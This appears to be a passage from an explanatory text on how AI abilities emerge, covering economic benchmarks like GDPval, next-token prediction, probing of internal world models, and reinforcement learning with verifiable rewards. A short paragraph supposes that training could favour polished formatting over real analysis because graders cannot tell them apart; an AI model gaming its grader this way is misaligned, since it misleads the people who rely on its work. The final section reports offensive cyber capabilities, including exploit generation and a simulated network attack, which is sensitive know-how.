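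AI companies use economic output as a measure of their own systems. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this measure is that other people have already decided which tasks are worth paying for. But like GDP, it omits unpaid work, such as a parent's care for a child.

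Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI turned the idea into a test in *GDPval* (2025). It covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any reference files and a finished product. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Its dollar value is the estimated time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage. This measures the cost of the labour, which may differ from what the work is worth to the buyer.

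For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74 per cent. Two experts gave the same verdict only 71 per cent of the time. They may also have recognised some of the AI work by its style, as the output of xAI's model Grok occasionally included its own name.

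Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on accuracy. GPT-5 could already inspect the files it produced, but did so in only 15 per cent of cases. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check them carefully, that share rose to 97 per cent and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

GDPval leaves out a large part of most jobs. Each request contains all the information needed, and the AI gets one attempt. The test excludes physical work, conversations with colleagues and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge. The AI's performance falls when the request gives less context, and finding out what a client wants can take a lot of a professional's time.

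*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead used whole freelance projects. The 240 projects, which include architecture, video, product design and game development, took people about 29 hours on average. The score is the share of projects where evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best system scored 2.5 per cent, only weeks after the leading model had come close to parity with experts on GDPval. Both tests measure economically valuable work, so the choice of tasks can affect results more than the choice of what is measured.

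Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* has since used the GDPval tasks to compare models with each other. It gives each model a web browser and a computer to run commands on, compares their work in pairs, and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. By November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. With margins of error of about 25 points, these three are effectively level. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 should win about 82 per cent of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has a fixed rating of 1600. No human professional takes part, so the ratings only rank the models and do not measure whether any of them is good enough to replace an expert.

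### General ability or a collection of jobs

A developer could also train a model on paid tasks and reward it whenever a client or an expert accepted its work. Many jobs need the same skills, such as reading instructions closely, planning and checking for mistakes. A network that had to learn 44 occupations might do better by learning those skills once than by learning a separate routine for each occupation.

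Rewarding paid work might produce a collection of specialists that has general ability only as a whole. Glukhov describes people and firms in a market as looking for a specialism they can sustain and trading with others for the rest, so an economy can build an airliner although no single person in it could. Near misses also earn nothing, so training might have to include simpler jobs that use parts of the harder skills, as with Lenski's digital organisms.

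The multitask problem would also arise here. A grader sees the finished report but may not be able to tell whether its author understood the business. If good formatting is an easier way to win comparisons than good analysis, training will favour formatting. Unlike the mechanic, a model in training has no fixed wage to keep it working on the unrewarded task, although its earlier training may have given it some useful habits.

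So far, most of the evidence concerns transfer from general training to paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's successive models improved roughly linearly on GDPval. But general ability and performance on paid work don't always rise together. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, it scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a general index of ability but about 45 Elo points lower on the GDPval tasks, which means winning about 44 per cent of comparisons with the older model. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have been doing less work on each task rather than lacking the skill. On a separate test built from projects lasting several weeks, its analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

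A better way to test whether paid work teaches a model general ability would be to train it on some occupations and evaluate it on dissimilar ones. If a model trained to edit films did well as a video technician, that would be little evidence of general ability, because the two jobs share software and vocabulary. The evidence would be much stronger if training on film editing and property sales made the model a better compliance officer.

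## Predicting text

Models that draft legal memos or edit spreadsheets began with pretraining. The developer collects a huge amount of writing and splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

The objective is to lower the *loss*, the average of −ln *p* over the correct tokens:

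loss = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The loss on a token is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of one and 0.69 nats if it gave a probability of one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

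Suppose the text reads "37+48=85" and "85" is a single token. A model that predicts only that a two-digit number comes next might give all 90 of them equal probability, for a loss of ln 90, or about 4.5 nats. If it also predicts that the answer ends in 5, nine candidates remain and the loss falls to about 2.2. If it gives "85" a probability of 99 per cent, the loss is 0.01. The loss therefore rewards partial versions of addition, much as Lenski's digital organisms needed rewards for simpler functions before they could evolve their hardest one.

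However, if such a token occurs once in a million tokens, learning to add lowers the average loss by only about 4.5 millionths of a nat. If "the" makes up 4 per cent of tokens, reducing the loss on it by a thousandth of a nat lowers the average about nine times as much. This suggests why rare skills may come late in training, although a skill that helps with many different tokens, such as following an argument, would lower the average loss far more.

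### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, was the first well-known sign of how much a text predictor could learn. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. OpenAI then tested it on other tasks without any further training. GPT-2 answered questions about a passage roughly as well as several systems trained on more than 100,000 example questions. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article, it wrote a summary, though by the standard measure its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It could also translate French into English, but the translations were poor.

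The translation is the most interesting of these, because OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages. About 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. Some English pages also contained a French sentence followed by an explanation, so the training text included a few examples of translation by accident.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. Users could describe a task in the prompt and add a few solved examples, and the model would often continue the pattern. It translated much better than GPT-2, unscrambled words, and used made-up words sensibly in sentences after reading their definitions. It got all or nearly all two-digit additions right but only about 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications.

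OpenAI checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums. A search of the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test found 17, and a search for 2,000 subtractions found two. Its 80 per cent score on such additions therefore can't have come mainly from recalling memorised answers. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which also looks like faulty calculation rather than recall. But the web contains many other worked sums, as well as explanations of how to add.

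GPT-3's arithmetic is a fairly good example of a by-product ability. Its training objective doesn't include arithmetic, and OpenAI chose the training text for breadth and quality, not to teach addition. Developers have since deliberately added code and mathematics to their training text, so similar claims about later models are weaker.

### The board behind the moves

GPT-3's answers alone can't show how it produced them. A predictor could in principle rely on a huge collection of statistical regularities about which tokens follow which, or it could form an internal description of what the text is about. The two are easier to tell apart in a small artificial world where researchers know all the facts.

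In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In this board game, two players take turns to place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Each game in the training data was just a list of squares, such as "D3, C5", with no description of the board, colours or rules.

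The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then used *probes* to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate program that learns to read a fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The best probe misjudged whether a square was empty, black or white 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network.

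A flexible probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, which would make its success weaker evidence that the network represents the board. Simple linear probes, which can do very little computation, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) corrected this conclusion by showing that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work well with those labels.

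A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc, then checked whether the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have averaged if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked just as well on positions that can't arise in a legal game, so the network could not have been trained on them.

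Training rewarded only the prediction of moves, so the internal board is a by-product. It is a modest one, because legal moves depend on the board and predicting them this well requires keeping track of it somehow. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that researchers have found similar tracking in chess models and in language models' representations of space and time. The paper defines a world model in this setting as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. The theorems about competent agents use the term slightly differently, to mean knowledge of what each action leads to.

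### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello the moves so far determine the board exactly. Readers of ordinary text usually have to work with uncertainty, for example about who committed the murder or whether the narrator is joking. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied whether networks represent that uncertainty too. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models.)

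One of their examples is a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know where in the pattern they are. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", it is equally likely that the 0 was random and the next digit is 0, or that the 1 was random and the next digit is 1. So after either "01" or "10", the next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1. But the following digit is certain to be 0 after "01", while after "10" it is 1 with probability 75 per cent.

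If a model trained only to predict the next digit discarded this difference, it would predict worse one step later. Shai and colleagues argue that good next-token prediction therefore requires a model to keep all information from the past that bears on the future, not only on the next token.

Shai and colleagues tested this on sources with three to five hidden states. With three states, a belief is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one source, the ideal beliefs form an intricate fractal. When the researchers fitted a flat projection of the network's 64-dimensional activations to those beliefs, the same fractal appeared, and it became clearer during training. It also appeared when they fitted the projection to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, but it vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

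For another source, many distinct beliefs led to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So the network had kept more information than it needed to predict the next token.

These sources use only two or three tokens. Real language would have far more possible hidden states than the network has dimensions, so a model would have to compress its beliefs, and nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs to compare with the model's. Shai and colleagues also didn't alter the activations, so they found that the beliefs are present but didn't find out how the network computes or uses them.

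### Concepts that a model has not written down

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a structure inside full-sized language models that they compare to the *global workspace* described in a theory of the human brain. According to the theory, most of the brain's specialised processes work separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and the person can report it.

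Gurnee and colleagues (2026) begin *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a measurement called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculate how a small change in a given layer's activations would alter the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. They average this over 1,000 passages so that it doesn't depend on any one context, which gives a direction in the activations for each token. The "J-space" is the part of the activations that a small number of these directions can account for, usually no more than 25 at once.

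In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

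The same concept might also be stored elsewhere in the activations, so Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each middle step without the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the outside part redirected the answer in 28 per cent of cases, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the change from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

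Many tasks don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions across many layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. It also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems less when Claude wrote out its working.

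This is probably the best evidence that a large language model computes with intermediate concepts, because changing a concept changes the answer in a predictable way. But the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the swaps often fail. When the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in a broader test and asked several questions about each, the expected answer came first in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. A transformer also lacks the feedback loops that the brain theory relies on, and Gurnee and colleagues found no clearly separate specialised processors. They take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

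Most of the experiments used models that had gone through further training, which is the main difficulty in identifying by-products of text prediction. The researchers compared one of these models with its *base model*, the version that had only learned to predict text. When told not to think of the Golden Gate Bridge while copying out a sentence, both versions still had part of the name in the J-space, but only the later version also regularly had words such as "damn" there. So text prediction seems to produce at least some of the structure, and later training seems to add the assistant's reactions. The evidence that models use the J-space to reason comes mainly from versions with further training.

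Anthropic was studying its own models, but outsiders had some influence on the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Researchers can also apply the lens to models that anyone can download.

### Good predictions from a bad map

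A model can predict very well and still have a poor understanding of what it predicts. For example, a version of Connect Four could have seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continue until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its choice is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example to argue that counting legal next moves is a weak test. They propose a stricter test called *compression*. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model that understands the situation should accept the same continuations after both.

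They tried it on taxi routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". One model learned from shortest routes and another from slightly varied shortest routes, as if traffic had changed the best route. A third learned from random routes. All three proposed a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

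All three models did badly on the compression test. The researchers also drew the map implied by routes from the model trained on random wandering, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

For that model, the conclusion now looks too strong. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its activations and found an accurate map. They could reliably read the taxi's current position from the activations for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they edited the activations to place the taxi somewhere else, the model usually chose the right turn for the new place. It made mistakes because its internal record of the taxi's position was sometimes wrong. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the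 signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can replace it. This happens most on long rides, when the taxi is still far from its destination. Training included almost no such rides. A typical ride started 9 moves from its destination in training, compared with 32 in the test.

The models trained on efficient routes come out of the new analysis much worse:

| Training routes | Compression score, out of 1 (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections read reliably (Beckmann and colleagues) |
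|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | at least 99% | 99.6% |

When Beckmann and colleagues continuously strengthened the signal for the correct position in the third model, its compression score improved from 0.52 to 0.69. This is still well below 1, so a weak signal may not explain all of the model's difficulties.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on their tests, but one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Experts rarely make pointless moves and efficient taxis rarely go round the block, so a model can predict either without knowing much about the rest of the board or the city. Training on human writing may have the same weakness, because people seldom describe things that nobody would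 do.

The design of the network matters as well as the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to the taxi model helped substantially, while making each layer wider hardly helped. A better network can therefore learn some of what another misses when trained on the same objective.

A model can also predict accurately without learning the laws behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted their positions accurately. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of further information about the forces. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have done this easily. But when they searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

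*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the difference as one between fitting the geometry of an orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, and finding the simple mechanism that causes it, as Isaac Newton did. Newton's law also explains tides and falling apples, but explaining them doesn't reduce a model's loss if that loss depends only on the next position of a planet. The failures of the taxi and orbit models show that accurate prediction isn't enough to establish that a model has such laws. They don't show that large models lack them, because modern language models are vastly larger and have far more varied data.

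### Errors that follow probability

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) argues that if text prediction shapes how a model works, traces of it might show up in tasks where probability should not matter. For example, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another has one correct solution, whether or not the hidden message is a likely sentence. The paper predicted that language models would still do better when the answer was probable text.

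*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. A general decoding skill should work about equally well on both, so GPT-4 was probably relying partly on guesses about what the message would say.

Other mistakes don't follow this pattern. Language models used to be bad at counting the letters in a word, and *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found almost no correlation between those errors and how common the word was, with coefficients from about −0.05 to 0.02.

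The cipher figures also come from a model that OpenAI released in 2023. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It handled unusual versions of common tasks much better, but it still performed better when the correct answer was a likely one. Models released in 2026 have had much more of this training, and many can write and run a program that solves a cipher exactly. The older results don't show how far the effect persists when these newer models work without such tools.

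### Whether the text supplies the abilities

A sceptic could accept all these abilities but credit them to the people who wrote the text, saying that prediction copies what humans already know how to do. Silver and colleagues similarly argued that an agent can learn from recorded data to solve only problems that are already largely solved in the data.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains how predicting text could teach a model how the world changes. Next-token prediction was not designed for this, but people constantly write about events, actions and their consequences. A sentence about someone dropping a glass trains a model to predict the result of an action. A detective story that begins with a body trains it to infer an action from its result.

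Whether these models are copying depends on what "copying" means. OpenAI's search of the training data for GPT-3's test sums makes it unlikely that the model was repeating stored answers. It may well have learned a method that people had written down, as a schoolchild does, in which case it has the ability but didn't invent the method. The Othello network is harder to explain as copying, because a program generated its games at random and the network had to infer the board from the moves, without any human explanation. But the process that produced the games already contained that structure, and the network only recovered it.

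Predicting a text can also take more skill than writing it. Someone who multiplies 37 by 41 can easily write "1,517 = 37 × 41". A model reading from left to right has to factorise 1,517 to predict what follows the equals sign, which is harder than multiplying. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used such examples to argue that the objective can reward abilities beyond human ones. Shai and colleagues make the related theoretical point that predicting a source often takes a more complicated mechanism than generating it. Still, these arguments concern what a perfect predictor would need. Factorising helps with very few tokens, and the two taxi models trained on efficient routes predicted turns very well without having anything close to a full map.

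The objective also rewards a model for reproducing human mistakes. If a fifth of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer, and the preceding text doesn't indicate which pages these are, the model minimises its loss by assigning that answer a probability of 20 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that fitting the distribution of text leads even well-trained base models to make certain kinds of errors. A model that can answer correctly may therefore still sometimes give the wrong answer, because it was trained to match the text.

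The sceptic is probably right that human writing supplied most of what language models know. But an ability learned from human writing is still a by-product if nobody set out to teach it. Whether prediction can also produce something new is a separate question. A cleaner test of it would be to train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. The experiment with planets was a small test of this sort. The model was given the orbits but not the law of gravity, and it learned to predict the orbits without finding the law.

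## Rewarding answers that can be checked

Text prediction rewards a model for reproducing common mistakes. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model instead writes its own answers to a problem and earns reward for those that pass an automatic check. It doesn't need a written solution to imitate, so in principle it could find methods that people have never written down.

### One round of training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known account of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 answers, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the answers differ. A program gives each answer a reward. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

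*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

Here *r* is the answer's reward. Training makes the network more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A right answer has a larger effect when it is rarer. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26.

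If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, even if one wrong answer failed only because of a slip in its last line. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs typically add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.

How often this happens depends on what the model can already do. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being right, about 15 per cent of groups contain at least one right answer. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of groups do. DeepSeek's training went through its questions only about 1.6 times, so a typical question got 16 or 32 attempts. The method works on problems that the model can already solve occasionally, and that ability has to come from pretraining.

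GRPO also keeps the model from changing too fast. It limits how much a single update can alter the probability of an answer, a technique called clipping, and penalises the model for moving far from an earlier copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 updates.

The reward depends only on the final answer, but training applies it to the whole response, including the reasoning. If the model makes an error in its reasoning and still reaches the right number, training reinforces the error too. Most errors lead to wrong answers, so over many thousands of problems training should still favour sound reasoning.

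### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It skipped the usual first stage of training the model to imitate worked solutions, hypothesising that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in a marked section before the answer. DeepSeek instructed the model to reason first but did not specify how.

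DeepSeek measured its model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians. The model's average share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's.

The model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often when it reconsidered a step. The reward didn't count length or reconsideration, so these habits increased it only indirectly, by leading to more correct answers, much as moving boxes increased the reward indirectly in hide-and-seek.

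Self-correction and longer answers are good candidates for by-product abilities, although the set-up and the earlier training both contributed. The score and the average answer length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already stopped to correct itself in some answers before any RL. They also noticed that GRPO usually divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. If one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which may account for some of the extra length.

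The reward also left out things that people wanted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model had limited ability to write and answer general questions. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the right language. In DeepSeek's tests, the language reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

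### Whether training adds abilities or draws them out

R1-Zero's base model already got AIME problems right about one time in six. RL may therefore have taught it new ways to solve problems, or it may have made it use more consistently the ones it had. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, then

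pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that answers a problem correctly 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in 256 tries. RL might then raise its success rate on a single try to 80 per cent, but the model could already find the answer before that training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one comparison, each version made 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems. Both solved the same 19, the base model solved another 4, and the RL-trained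 version solved none that the base model had missed.

A base model can overtake its RL-trained version when both get many attempts, because RL makes answers less varied. Suppose the base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and RL raises one chance to 90 per cent and cuts the other to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

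Lucky guesses make this test less reliable. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64 per cent chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found that most of these problems had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing the tests. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted a correct mathematical answer only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. By that stricter measure, the RL-trained model they studied stayed ahead of its base model on AIME however many attempts each had.

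The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. If an ability is something a system can do reliably, then raising a success rate from 1 to 80 per cent creates one, even though the base model could occasionally produce the same solution. Somebody who needs a proof and can't check it gets little use from a model that is right once in a hundred tries. If any chance of success counts, the base model can already "solve" almost everything given unlimited attempts, because it gives almost any string of text some tiny probability. The more useful question is whether RL can make a model solve problems that its base model would practically never solve.

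In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia argued that rewarding checkable answers can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, if training lasts long enough and covers enough kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest, such as on logic puzzles. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model did worse than the original when both had many attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' results. The original model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it was not simply a text predictor.

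A cleaner test uses skills that a model can't have seen before. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names. They taught a model each function separately, then used RL on problems that combined two. The model became better at combining three or more, which it had not practised. RL on single functions didn't have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate correct solutions to the combined problems. So RL taught the model to combine skills it already had.

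*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this can let models solve problems that were previously out of reach. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It completes all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so even with 256 tries it has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it solves the whole problem 36 per cent of the time. In the study, models trained with RL only on single algebraic steps could then solve multi-step problems that had been beyond them. The study also found that raising the total reward could make models worse at particular skills.

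These results are fairly compatible. Training on short problems, which the model solves often enough to learn from, can make long ones solvable. RL on problems the model already solves occasionally is more likely to make its answers consistent and less varied. Neither finding shows RL creating a skill from nothing, and GRPO cannot do so from a group of answers that all fail.

### Rewards that should not work

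Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) produced the strangest evidence on this question. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. They then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
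| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards handed out at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, although they contain no information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues trace this to clipping, which happens to favour whatever the model already does often. Before training, the model wrote computer code to work through about 65 per cent of the problems, and it was more accurate when it did, even though it couldn't run the code. After training, even with spurious rewards, that share rose to over 90 per cent. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

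Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or nothing from most of the spurious rewards. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found another likely reason for the difference. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH-500 problem, the same Qwen model could complete the rest word for word more than half the time, so the problems were probably in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped.

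A large gain after RL does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward. To show that, researchers also need a control with random rewards and test problems newer than the model's training text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gain on AIME is much larger than any that random rewards have produced, but the competition took place months before DeepSeek released the base model, so the problems may have been in its pretraining text.

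### From mathematics to other subjects

If RL on mathematics taught a general skill such as checking one's work, it should also help with problems outside mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models on tests of mathematics, science, programming, planning and following instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere, and some had got worse.

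The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once by RL and once by having it imitate worked solutions. The RL version also improved in other subjects, while the imitating version often lost general abilities. Imitation also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than RL did. This makes sense because in RL a model learns from answers it wrote itself, whereas imitation pushes it towards text it would have been unlikely to write.

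This is good evidence of transfer, since the training contained no planning or instruction tasks. But the result comes from one family of models, and another Qwen model improved even with random rewards. Repeating the experiment with random rewards would help show how much of the improvement came from practising mathematics and how much would have come from any RL.

Transfer also seems to depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with RL on six kinds of problem. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, even when the training problems came from a different field. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless they practised them directly. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that practice at combining their invented functions helped the model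 with an arithmetic puzzle only if it already knew the basic operations the puzzle required.

### Mythos Preview's security skills

Anthropic made a much larger claim of transfer in April 2026, when it attributed Claude Mythos Preview's security skills to general improvements in areas such as programming rather than to explicit training. Carlini and colleagues describe an experiment in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

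Outside tests support the claim that Claude Mythos Preview has unusually strong cyber capabilities, though they don't show how it gained them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model completed 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

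Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence that it is much better at finding flaws is weaker. Companies reported far more flaws after its release, but they were also spending far more on looking. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

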